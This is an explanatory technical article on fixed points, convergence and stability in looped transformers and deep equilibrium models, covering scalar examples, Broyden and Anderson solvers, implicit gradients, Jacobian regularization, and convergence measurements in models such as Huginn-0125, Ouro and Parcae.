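# Fixed points in looped, weight-tied and recurrent-depth transformers

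## What is a fixed point in a transformer that reuses its layers?

A looped transformer, also called a weight-tied or recurrent-depth transformer, is a neural network that applies one block of layers several times with the same weights. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most large language models, passes its input once through layers that all have different weights. Because each repetition in a looped transformer acts on the output of the previous one, the result can stop changing, cycle, or keep moving. A fixed point is a result that one more repetition leaves unchanged.

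Most reasoning models work through hard problems by writing intermediate steps as a chain of thought, which a person can read. A looped model can do part of this work in the vectors that pass from one repetition to the next. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) calls these vectors "latent thoughts". Nobody can read them as text, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) warns that moving reasoning into them reduces both control and interpretability.

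### A stack of layers and a loop

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then does two things. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. The layer adds both results to the vectors that it received, so that a running sum, the residual stream, passes through the whole model. Leaving out normalization, a layer turns the matrix of vectors X into X′ like this:

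X̂ = X + Attn(X), then X′ = X̂ + MLP(X̂).

Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size. Some models rescale only the copy passed to attention or the MLP (pre-norm), while others rescale the running sum itself (post-norm).

An ordinary transformer with twelve layers computes B12(B11(…B1(x)…)), that is, twelve different functions, each applied once. A looped transformer computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t); x),

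where x is the input, h(t) is the state after t loops (the vectors at all token positions), and F is the loop map. F can contain several layers. What matters is that the model applies the whole of F, then the same F again.

Only a looped transformer has fixed points in the literal sense. If a state h* satisfies F(h*; x) = h*, every further loop returns it unchanged. An ordinary transformer applies each layer only once. If layer 7 happens to return a state unchanged, that state then goes to layer 8, a different function that may change it. If the vectors hardly change across layers 8 to 10, it is because three different functions each happened to have little effect.

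One formal objection is that any deep network can be rewritten as a weight-tied network of the same depth, with a linear increase in width (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019, *Deep Equilibrium Models*). For a twelve-layer network, the state can be divided into twelve compartments, and a single map can fill compartment 1 from the input, compartment 2 from compartment 1 using B2, and so on. After twelve applications, every compartment holds its final value and further applications change nothing. This state is a fixed point of the map, but it only records one ordinary forward pass and would exist whatever the weights were, so it doesn't show whether the original layers approach an equilibrium.

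### Recurrence over depth and recurrence over words

Older recurrent neural networks also update a state step by step, but their steps run along the text. The network reads a word, updates a fixed-size vector, and reads the next word. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) made the steps run over depth instead. Their model revises the vectors at all positions in parallel, then revises them all again. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) draws a related contrast between "horizontal" reasoning, which writes more tokens, and "vertical" reasoning, which repeats a block without lengthening the text.

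A recurrent network that processes a text receives a new input at every step, so the map acting on its state changes from word to word, and fixed points make sense only if the input is held constant. In a looped transformer, the text stays the same while the loops run, so each text has its own map F(·; x) and its own possible fixed points. The state is also much larger than a recurrent network's and grows with the text. Huginn-0125, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, uses a vector of 5,280 numbers for each token, so its state for a text of 100 tokens has 528,000 numbers. When a looped language model generates an answer, it still has an outer loop over tokens, and it runs its loops over depth for each new one.

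### The smallest possible loop

Almost all the vocabulary can be learned on a map with a single number as its state:

h ← a·h + e, with e = 1 and a start at h = 0.

Here e plays the part of the input, and a says how much of the old state survives one loop.

| a | First states | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| −0.9 | 0, 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 | settles at about 0.53, alternating above and below it |
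| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | grows without end |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates for ever |

A fixed point has to satisfy h* = a·h* + 1, which gives h* = 1/(1 − a). Subtracting this equation from the update leaves

h(t+1) − h* = a·(h(t) − h*),

so each loop multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a. With a = 0.5 the distance halves. With a = −0.9 it loses a tenth of its size and the state changes sides. With a = −1 there is a fixed point at 0.5, and a state that starts exactly there stays, but every other state keeps its distance and hops from side to side. That is the simplest orbit: a state that keeps circling without settling. With a = 1 the equation has no solution at all, and the state drifts, which means that it neither settles nor repeats. (When a single token's vector moves steadily in one direction, the literature calls it a "slider".)

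A loop may never reach a fixed point, even if one exists. With a = 2, there is a fixed point at −1, but the state's distance from it doubles with every loop. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, points out that rounding errors alone are enough to push a state off a fixed point that does not attract nearby states, so repeating the loop will rarely if ever end there.

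The fixed point lies at e/(1 − a), so it depends on the input through e. If the input only set the starting state and the loop were h ← 0.5·h, every starting state would converge to 0, and the result would no longer depend on the input. Feeding the input into every loop is called input injection, or recall, and Labovich calls a loop without it autonomous. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced Huginn-0125 in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They justify injection by comparison with gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps and needs the data at each step.

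### Contractions, several resting places, and slow points

With a = 0.5 the map brings any two states closer together. A map with this property is a contraction, provided that the shrinkage has a uniform bound: there must be a constant c below 1 such that

‖F(h) − F(g)‖ ≤ c·‖h − g‖ for all states h and g.

Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction of an ordinary vector space, with factor c < 1, has exactly one fixed point, and that iteration converges to it from any starting point. After t loops, the state's distance from the fixed point is at most cᵗ times its initial distance. There can't be two fixed points because the contraction would have to bring them closer together, but a fixed point doesn't move. Iteration converges because each step is at most c times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps is finite and the state must approach a limit.

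Labovich notes that a contraction that does not include the input sends every input to the same answer. Input injection avoids this problem by giving each input x its own map and its own fixed point. Contraction is still a very demanding condition, because it must hold for all pairs of states, including pairs that no text would produce.

A map that is not a contraction can have several fixed points. For example, the map h ← tanh(2h) has three, where tanh is a smooth function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Repeating the map from any positive start leads to about 0.96, and from any negative start to about −0.96. The third fixed point is 0, which repels nearby values. The final state therefore depends on the starting state. A looped model is path-independent if it reaches the same final state for a given input from any starting state. Geiping and colleagues start Huginn's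 state from random numbers, relying on earlier findings that random starts together with input injection promote path independence.

Small steps also don't prove that a state is approaching a fixed point. The map h ← h + h² + 0.001 has no fixed point, because h² would have to equal −0.001. Near h = 0, though, each loop moves the state by only about a thousandth. A state that starts at −0.5 takes roughly a hundred loops to get past 0.5, then grows without bound. The neighbourhood of 0 is a slow point, where the loop map changes the state very little but doesn't leave it fixed. Someone who checked only the step size for fifty loops would probably conclude that this state had settled.

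### From one number to half a million

For a state with many numbers the factor a becomes a matrix. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one loop as

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e),

where A carries the old state forward, B brings in the input e, and R holds everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLPs. Dropping R leaves h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e, the scalar example in matrix form. In place of the size of a stands the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues (the factors by which the matrix stretches its own special directions). A radius below 1 makes the linear system stable, a radius above 1 makes it unstable, and a radius of exactly 1 is the marginal case. Prairie and colleagues gloss the marginal case as oscillatory, which fits a = −1. With a = 1 and a constant input, as the table shows, it can also mean growth without end.

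Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, and a complex pair rotates the state as well as scaling it. If the pair has magnitude 0.9, the state spirals into the fixed point. If it has magnitude 1, the state circles the fixed point forever, much as it alternated between two values when a = −1.

The real loop includes R, so the matrix to look at is the Jacobian: the derivatives of every number in the new state with respect to every number in the old one. Close to a fixed point,

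F(h* + δ; x) ≈ h* + J·δ,

where δ is a small disturbance and J the Jacobian at h*. One loop turns δ into J·δ, and t loops turn it into Jᵗ·δ. If the spectral radius of J lies below 1, small disturbances die out and the fixed point is locally attractive. If it lies above 1, at least one direction leads away. At exactly 1 the linear approximation cannot decide, and convergence, if there is any, is very slow. For the 100-token Huginn state J would have 528,000 rows and as many columns, about 280 billion entries, so nobody writes it out in full.

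A spectral radius describes the loop only near one fixed point for one input, whereas a contraction constrains all states. It also describes long-run behaviour, which can differ greatly from the effect of a single loop. For example, the two-by-two matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 10 in the upper right corner and 0 in the lower left has a spectral radius of 0.5. Yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), about ten times as long, before later applications shrink it towards zero. The most a matrix can stretch a vector in one application is its spectral norm. Prairie and colleagues use this name where their condition concerns the spectral radius, but the error doesn't matter for Parcae, their own looped model, because its A is diagonal and the two quantities are therefore equal. The spectral radius of A is also not that of J, because constraining A controls the linear part of the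 loop but not R.

A cyclic fixed point also describes the states between layers. Suppose a loop applies layers B1 to Bk in order and returns the state h* unchanged. The state can still change within the loop, as B1 turns h* into B1(h*), B2 turns that into another state, and so on until Bk returns h*. Blayney and colleagues prove that each intermediate state is itself a fixed point of the loop that starts at the next layer. For B1(h*), the proof is to apply B1 to both sides of Bk(…B1(h*)…) = h*, and the same step works for the later states. Each layer outputs the same state on every loop, but different layers can output very different states, so the model repeats a closed path through its state space.

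### The Universal Transformer and its halting rule

The Universal Transformer, introduced by Dehghani and colleagues in 2018, repeats a single layer, attention followed by a "transition function", with the same weights at every position and every step. It was built for tasks such as translation, so it has one such loop for reading the input and another for writing the output. Neither loop strictly iterates one fixed map, because each step adds a signal to the state that encodes the token's position and the step number. The map at step 5 therefore differs slightly from the map at step 4, and a state that step 4 leaves unchanged may change at step 5. Chen's model also adds a learned vector for each step, so that the block can distinguish early steps from late ones. Geiping and colleagues tried giving Huginn's block the step number but decided against it, because it interacted badly with path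 independence and the resulting models could not extrapolate.

The other new element was a stopping rule, Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves had proposed in 2016 for recurrent networks. At each step, the model computes a number p between 0 and 1 from each position's state and adds it to that position's running total. A position halts when its total would cross a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a token receives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in its first three steps. Its total is 0.7 after two steps, and the third would raise it to 1.2, so the token halts at the third step with a remainder of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. In the published code, each new state enters a running output with weight p, except the last, whose weight is the remainder. The token's output then stays constant while other tokens continue until all have halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps.

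A halted token's output stops changing because the halting rule copies it forward, not because it has reached a fixed point. Applying the layer again might well change it. To stop at a fixed point, a rule would have to compare successive states. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) interprets the deep equilibrium model of Bai and colleagues as a Universal Transformer with an implicit rule of this kind, which stops the whole model once its states converge.

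The learned halting rule had some success at spending more computation on harder inputs. On bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks, Dehghani and colleagues counted an average of 2.3 steps per position when a question depended on one fact from the story, 3.1 with two facts and 3.8 with three. On LAMBADA, where a model has to guess the last word of a passage, the halting model took 8.2 steps on average and reached a test perplexity of 142, compared with 319 for a model with a fixed 6 steps (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the text, so lower is better). Models trained with a fixed 8 and 9 steps reached 202 and 239, so the number of steps alone does not explain the difference. The team suggests that halting may act as a regularizer, which helps keep a model from overfitting. In translation, halting made results slightly worse.

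Later work has reported problems with the rule. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes the developers of PonderNet, a successor method, who found the rule "notably unstable" and sensitive to the setting that balances accuracy against computation. The paper also describes a broader trend of leaving the rule out. Chen trained a Universal Transformer with the rule to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. The number of steps it learned to take barely grew with the length of the path, and from 8 hops onward its answers were no better than chance. In Chen's own model, as in Huginn, the user sets the number of loops.

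### The main designs

Geiping and colleagues named the three parts that many recent models share. A *prelude* of ordinary layers turns the text into an embedded input e, the *recurrent block* runs in a loop, and a *coda* of ordinary layers turns the final state into a prediction of the next token. Huginn-0125 has eight layers, with 2 in the prelude, 4 in the recurrent block and 2 in the coda, but with 32 loops the text passes through 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132 layers.

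 During training the number of loops is random, with a mean of 32, so that the model learns to work at many depths.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers four times and has no prelude, coda or input injection. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted pretrained, non-looped models such as Llama 3.2 1B into looped ones. The table's figures for Huginn, Ouro, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae come from the comparison by Blayney and colleagues.

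| Model | Layers before / in / after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer (2018) | 0 / 1 / 0 | fixed number, or halting rule | no | on the running sum, after attention and after the transition function |
| Deep equilibrium model (2019) | one tied transformation | no set number; a solver seeks the fixed point | yes | layer normalization in the transformer version |
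| Huginn-0125 (2025) | 2 / 4 / 2 | 32 on average | yes | before attention and MLP, on the running sum, and again after each loop |
| Ouro 1.4B (2025) | 0 / 24 / 0 | 4 | no | before and after attention and MLP, and on the state after each loop |
| Retrofitted Llama (2025) | 4 / 6 / 4 | 32 | yes | before attention and MLP only |
| Parcae (2026) | 2 / 2 / 2, 4 / 4 / 4 or 6 / 6 / 6 | 8 on average | yes | before attention and MLP; also on the injected input |

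Outer normalization, used in Huginn and Ouro, rescales the state at the end of each loop. This keeps the state's size constant, so it can't grow without bound, but the state can still cycle or drift instead of settling at a fixed point.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), two small models from 2025 that solve puzzles such as sudoku, do not fit the table's columns because they nest one loop inside another. Blayney and colleagues found that three of the four language models in the table settle for nearly all tokens, while Ouro, the only one without input injection, keeps drifting.

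## How does a deep equilibrium model find its fixed point and learn from it?

A looped transformer runs its block a certain number of times and passes on whatever state it has by then, settled or not. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) passes on the fixed point itself. Papers on DEQs usually write z for the state and f for the loop map, so the output is the state z* that solves

z* = f(z*; x).

Bai and colleagues proposed the design in 2019 after noticing that the states of trained weight-tied networks tended to converge to a fixed point as the number of repetitions grew. When the states converge, a program can search for the fixed point directly instead of running the loop. The team built one version around a transformer layer and another around TrellisNet, a weight-tied network that combines neighbouring positions by convolution instead of attention. They also proved that stacking a second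 DEQ on the first adds no expressive power, because a single larger DEQ can solve for both states together.

### Finding the fixed point without looping

The function g(z) = f(z; x) − z is zero exactly where f leaves z unchanged, so any root-finding method can be used to search for a fixed point. Newton's method approximates g by a linear function at the current state and moves to the point where that linear function is zero. This requires the inverse of g's Jacobian, which is far too large to compute for a transformer.

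Broyden's method, which Bai and colleagues chose, builds an approximate inverse from its previous steps. It starts with minus the identity matrix. After each step, it compares how far z moved with how much g changed, and adds a small correction so that the approximation matches the two changes. It stops when g is close enough to zero or after a maximum number of steps.

For a single number, Broyden's method draws a straight line through the last two points and moves to where that line crosses zero. In the earlier example with a = 2, z ← 2z + 1, the loop moves away from its fixed point at −1, and g(z) = z + 1. Broyden's first step is the same as one plain loop and moves z from 0 to 1. Over that step g rises from 1 to 2, so the line has a slope of 1 and crosses zero at z = −1, where the second step lands. Transformer layers are not linear, and a DEQ transformer typically needs around 30 evaluations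 of f.

Anderson acceleration, the other common choice, keeps the last few states and their residuals (the values of g). It chooses weights that bring the weighted average of the residuals as close to zero as possible, then continues from the average of the states under the same weights. Whichever method finds z*, the model discards the intermediate states.

On WikiText-103, a corpus of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia, the 2019 DEQs slightly outperformed layered networks of the same size and used far less memory. The baseline, Transformer-XL, is a transformer that can also attend to saved states from the preceding stretch of text.

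| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 110M | 23.6 | 9.0 GB |
| DEQ transformer | 110M | 23.2 | 3.7 GB |
| Transformer-XL, 16 weight-tied layers | 138M | 34.9 | 6.8 GB |
| DEQ transformer, small | 138M | 32.4 | 1.1 GB |
| TrellisNet, 70 layers | 180M | 29.2 | 24.7 GB |
| DEQ TrellisNet | 180M | 29.0 | 3.3 GB |

The memory figures leave out the word embeddings. The DEQ transformer saved memory but took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.8 times as long to run. The largest Transformer-XL at the time, with 257 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 18.7, and the team did not train a DEQ of that size.

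### Learning from the end point alone

Training a network requires knowing how the loss changes with each weight. Ordinary networks use backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers and needs the stored output of each one. A loop that runs K times needs K sets of stored outputs, so memory grows in proportion to K, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes. A DEQ avoids this by differentiating the equation z* = f(z*; x) directly.

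Let θ be a weight of f. A change in θ affects z* directly, because f contains θ, and indirectly, because f also takes z* as an argument and z* has moved. With J for the Jacobian of f at z*, the chain rule gives

dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + J · dz*/dθ.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − J) · dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ, and so

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ.

This formula follows from the implicit function theorem. It is easy to check on z = a·z + b·x, where every quantity is a single number, J is a, and the fixed point is z* = bx/(1 − a). For the weight b, ∂f/∂b is x, so the formula gives x/(1 − a), which matches the derivative of bx/(1 − a) with respect to b. For the weight a, ∂f/∂a is z*, so the formula gives z*/(1 − a) = bx/(1 − a)², which also matches the direct derivative. With a = 0.5 and b = x = 1, the fixed point is 2 and its derivative with respect to a is 4. Raising a to 0.51 moves the fixed point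 to about 2.041, close to the predicted 2.04.

For a between −1 and 1, the factor 1/(1 − a) equals the infinite sum 1 + a + a² + a³ + …, in which each successive term is the weight's effect carried through one more loop. Ordinary backpropagation through K loops adds up the first K terms, while the implicit formula gives the whole sum directly.

No one computes (I − J)⁻¹ for a real model. Training needs only a single row vector u = v·(I − J)⁻¹, where v says how the loss changes with z*. Multiplying out shows that u satisfies

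u = u·J + v,

which is another fixed-point equation, this time a linear one. The same solvers work on it, and each step costs one product of a vector with J, which standard software computes without writing J out. In the 2019 experiments this backward solve took far fewer steps than the forward one.

Every quantity in these formulas is evaluated at z*, so the backward pass needs only the fixed point, the input and the weights. It needs no intermediate states, however many steps the solver took. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) points out that the solver itself also uses memory, both in training and at inference, because Broyden's method stores its corrections and Anderson's method stores its past states.

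When an eigenvalue of J is close to 1, a tiny change in a weight moves the fixed point a long way and the gradient becomes huge. In the scalar example, 1/(1 − a) is 10 for a = 0.9 and 100 for a = 0.99. Plain looping also slows down. Shrinking the distance from the fixed point a thousandfold takes about 10 loops for a = 0.5, 66 for a = 0.9 and nearly 690 for a = 0.99. If an eigenvalue is exactly 1, I − J has no inverse and the formula fails. *DEFlow* (2026), which uses a DEQ in reinforcement learning, therefore requires I − J to be invertible.

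By contrast, an eigenvalue of −1 gives a factor of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the gradient is well behaved even though a plain loop would oscillate around the fixed point forever. The formula also works at a = 2, where the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … diverges. The fixed point is then −bx, and its derivative with respect to b is −x, which equals x/(1 − 2). A DEQ can therefore learn from a fixed point even if running its layer in a loop would move the state away from that point.

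### What goes wrong

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, object that a DEQ's equation may have no solution or more than one, which leaves the model's output ill-defined. If a transformer's layer ends in layer normalization, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, because the layer is a continuous map with bounded output. But there may be many fixed points, and none of them has to attract nearby states.

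In practice, solving also becomes harder as the model improves. In 2019, Bai and colleagues saw the number of Broyden steps gradually increase over epochs (passes through the training data) and suspected that training was enlarging J. Two years later, they reported that a DEQ can need more than three times as many steps by the end of training, even if its design guarantees convergence. They read this as a tendency to learn "deeper" networks. That seems plausible, since taking more loops to reach a fixed point lets the model apply more operations in sequence, and the ordinary loss doesn't penalize the extra loops.

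The usual response is to cap the number of solver steps, but a capped solver may stop short of the fixed point, and training then applies the gradient formula at a state where it doesn't hold. In the 2021 experiments, stopping a trained DEQ transformer after 12 evaluations instead of 30 raised its perplexity from 24.0 to 29.2. Training with fewer than 20 evaluations often diverged. Small design changes could have the same effect. When layer normalization was moved from the end of the layer to the inputs of its two parts, training diverged after about 25,000 steps. Without weight normalization, which controls the size of the weights, the solver failed at around 18,000 steps.

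### Penalizing the Jacobian or constraining the weights

The 2021 remedy adds a penalty on J to the training loss. What matters for stability is the spectral radius, but estimating it at every training step would cost too much. Bai and colleagues penalize the Frobenius norm instead, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral radius. It also has a cheap estimate. If ε is a vector of independent random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the squared length of εᵀJ equals the squared Frobenius norm on average. The penalty is therefore

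γ · ‖εᵀJ‖² / d,

where d is the number of entries in the state and γ sets the strength. One random vector per training step proved enough, at about the cost of one step of the backward solve.

The Frobenius norm is a very loose bound on the spectral radius. If J is 0.5 times the identity matrix and the state has a million entries, the spectral radius is 0.5 and the Frobenius norm is 500. The penalty therefore pushes J in a useful direction but guarantees nothing. In practice, it helped a good deal. The DEQ transformer needed 12 evaluations instead of 30, and its training time fell from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of Transformer-XL, while its perplexity worsened from 24.0 to 24.9. The version with the displaced layer normalization, which had diverged without the penalty, reached a perplexity of 24.5 with it. On ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, the penalty reduced an image DEQ's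 evaluations from 27 to 14 and its accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. The team concedes that the penalty only eases the growing instability, and that too strong a penalty lowers accuracy.

Winston and Kolter instead restrict the weights so that exactly one fixed point exists. Their network has the form z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They write the weight matrix as

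W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, with m > 0,

and let training choose A and B freely. The symmetric part of I − W is then mI + AᵀA, which is positive in every direction however A and B turn out. The theory of monotone operators, a branch of convex analysis, guarantees a unique fixed point for every input under this condition, and the implicit gradient always exists too.

The condition is weaker than contraction. If the state is a single number, B cancels out and W = 1 − m − A², which can be any number below 1, including −3. Consider z ← max(0, −3z + 4). Its only fixed point is 1, but looping from 0 alternates between 4 and 0 forever. Damped iteration, which moves the state only part of the way to its new value at each step, converges to 1. With a step of one fifth, the first three states after 0 are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. Winston and Kolter mostly use a faster related method, Peaceman–Rachford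 splitting, which converges for any step size but requires inverting a matrix that contains W.

Even though this weight form guarantees a unique solution, a solver can fail to find it. When they trained networks with the same weight form using Broyden's method, training diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 iterations allowed. With splitting, their best network reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about a million parameters, although the number of solver steps still grew during training.

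Nobody has shown that this approach extends to large transformers. The proof covers a single nonlinearity applied to Wz + Ux + b, and attention doesn't have that form. In 2021 Bai and colleagues criticized such constraints as inflexible and hard to scale. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) enlarges the set of permitted networks by measuring distance with a weighted inner product. In *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025), Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues accept the stricter condition and constrain a linear recurrent network so that it contracts, which lets plain iteration find the fixed point. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) addresses only the slowness, by training a model to map intermediate solver states directly to the equilibrium in a few steps.

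### Attractor Models: propose, then solve

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) brought equilibrium solving back to language modelling. Blayney and colleagues had found that most tokens in looped language models settle at a fixed point, which led Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad to solve for that point.

Their Attractor Model has two parts. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first turns the text into a proposal y₀. This proposal already lives in the space of output embeddings, so the model could decode it into a prediction of the next token straight away. A smaller weight-tied module then refines it by solving

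y* = T(y* + y₀),

and the model decodes y*. The solver is Anderson acceleration with a memory of five states. It starts at y₀ and stops when the relative residual falls below a few ten-thousandths, or after 32 or 64 steps depending on the model's size. A classical DEQ, by contrast, starts from zero and has to construct the whole representation inside the solve.

For most of their language experiments, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also simplify the gradient by replacing (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity matrix. In the scalar example, this turns x/(1 − a) into x, which has the right sign but the wrong size when a is below 1. At a = 2 the sign would also be wrong, so the shortcut relies on the loop being well behaved near its fixed point. In a test with 60 million parameters, the full backward solve improved perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91, while taking 4.8 times the memory and 2.7 times the time.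 However, the settings for the 770M model list a full solve by Anderson acceleration.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained three sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared them with ordinary transformers and with Parcae.

| Size | Layers in backbone + attractor | Validation perplexity: transformer / Parcae / Attractor | LAMBADA perplexity: transformer / Parcae / Attractor |
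|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 7 + 1 | 21.48 / 19.06 / 18.30 | 127.39 / 80.64 / 68.02 |
| 370M | 15 + 2 | 15.79 / 14.49 / 14.03 | 40.77 / 32.74 / 27.14 |
| 770M | 35 + 2 | 13.08 / 12.49 / 12.09 | 22.37 / 19.71 / 15.21 |

Training took 25–31% less computation than Parcae's, and memory use stayed nearly flat as the number of solver steps rose. The paper's abstract claims that the 770M model outperforms a 1.3B transformer trained on twice as much text. The results support this on two of four measures, LAMBADA and CORE (an average over benchmark tasks). The larger transformer has better validation perplexity, 11.95 against 12.09, and a small lead on an extended version of CORE. The abstract of *Solve the Loop* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 omits this claim.

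It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the equilibrium, because the Attractor Model has about twice as many distinct layers as the transformer it is compared with. At the nominal 770M size, the listed settings give the Attractor Model 37 layers and the transformer 18, with the same width. That doesn't fit with an equal parameter count unless the transformer keeps a large share of its parameters outside its layers.

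The more informative comparison is with a classical DEQ at 60 million parameters, which reached a perplexity of 42.18 in an average of 14.6 solver steps. Sharing one matrix between input and output embeddings lowered the perplexity to 38.74, and the full Attractor design lowered it to 34.05 in 8.4 steps. With the full design, 99.7% of tokens converged within the step limit. This fell to 71.3% when the solver started from zero instead of from the proposal, and to 12.4% when it started from the proposal but didn't receive it at every step.

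The method also works on puzzles, where the previous round's answer replaces the backbone's proposal. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the model solved 91.4% of the hard sudokus in one benchmark and 93.1% of the mazes in another. TRM scored zero on both at that size. At 7 million parameters, TRM did much better than the model, solving 74.7% of the sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes, compared with 54.3% and 46.7%.

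Once trained, the language models hardly need their solver. Decoding the proposal y₀ directly, without refinement, gives quality at or near that of the fully solved state, and at 140M it matches or beats Parcae with eight loops. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization". They explain that the gradient passes through y* to the backbone, and since y₀ and y* lie in the same space, a backbone with enough capacity learns to produce the solved state itself, leaving the attractor module almost nothing to change. Watching such a model settle within a step or two would therefore reveal little about how it reached its prediction, because the backbone computes most of the solved state before the solver starts.

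They also argue that training on equilibria keeps the loop contractive. The gradient blows up as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, and they think this stops gradient descent from pushing the eigenvalue past 1.

But an eigenvalue can also leave the safe range through −1 or as part of a complex pair, and I − J stays invertible in both cases. For these cases, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad appeal to their simplified gradient, but that gradient keeps only the first term of the sum and doesn't blow up anywhere. A finite training step could also make an eigenvalue jump over 1. Another reason for doubt is that the equilibria of DEQs have historically become harder to solve for as training went on.

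### Solver steps and reasoning steps

A DEQ's solver may converge reliably even if repeatedly applying the model's layer does not. In 2019 Bai and colleagues found that when they repeatedly applied the layer of a trained weight-tied transformer, the states tended to oscillate around a fixed point without reaching it. Newton and quasi-Newton methods such as Broyden's reached the fixed point much more easily.

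A solver's intermediate states also differ from those of a plain loop, which computes each state by applying f to the previous one. Broyden's method extrapolates and Anderson's method mixes several earlier results, so a solver can pass through states that f would never have produced. Different solvers take different routes to the same z*, or may reach different fixed points if there are several. The exact gradient depends only on z*, so training does not optimize the intermediate states to be meaningful partial answers.

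Reading a solver's successive states as a chain of thought would therefore be a mistake. In Attractor Models, every state from y₀ to y* can be decoded into words, but a sequence of increasingly good guesses may only reflect how Anderson acceleration converges on a root. Finding out what the model's own loop does requires running f repeatedly from the model's usual starting state and checking whether it reaches the same fixed point as the solver.

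## Do trained looped language models settle, circle or drift?

Geiping and colleagues ran this check on Huginn. They let its loop run 128 times, four times the average number in training, and took the last state as an approximate limit. Then they measured each token's distance from that limit after every loop. Huginn isn't trained to reach a fixed point. Its loss depends only on how well it predicts the next token, and backpropagation covers only the last eight loops.

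### Convergence, orbits and sliders in Huginn

Many tokens settled anyway, but at very different speeds. In one text, containing an unsafe question and the model's reply, the states took longest to settle on the key words of the question and at the start of the reply. Three dots in the text were identical tokens but behaved differently, so the speed depends on the context as well as on the token. On the word "school", the distance to the limit went up and down instead of falling steadily.

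Geiping and colleagues drew these paths using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They plotted each token's path in the first six directions, two at a time. In a maths question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state of the token "3" circled in all three plots, which makes it an orbit. They often saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of the answer. The token "wrong" from the unsafe question was a slider, moving steadily in one direction. A circling point in these plots shows that the state is moving. But because the plots cover only six directions of a vector of 5,280 numbers, a state could still be moving in other directions when its plotted point is at rest.

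They tentatively suggest that orbits could serve a similar purpose to the periodic patterns other researchers found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, and that a slider could let the model count its loops. Both ideas come from a handful of examples. Testing them would require changing an orbit or a slider and checking whether the model's answer changes.

They also started the loop from several random states and saw the same fixed points, orbits and sliders each time. They call this path independence, but for orbits it is weaker than reaching the same final state, because the final state depends on the iteration at which the model stops.

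### Four models over 128 loops

Blayney and colleagues repeated the measurement on four models: Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, the retrofitted Llama and the 770M version of Parcae. As input they used 256 random problems from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, each followed by its reference solution. After every loop r they recorded the output of each layer l in the block and computed its distance from the same layer's output at loop 128:

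‖h(l, r) − h(l, 128)‖.

In Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae this distance fell rapidly and the states settled. Ouro's states kept drifting.

The distance is zero at loop 128 for every model by construction, so the result depends on how the distance shrinks before then. If a state settles, its distance falls close to zero early and stays there. A state that moves the same amount in the same direction on every loop is still halfway from its final position at loop 64. The measure can't distinguish a state that never settles from one that would settle after loop 128. The test also goes further beyond training for some models than for others, since 128 loops is 32 times Ouro's usual number but only 4 times Huginn's. That difference alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Parcae trained with 8 loops on average and still settled at 16 times that number.

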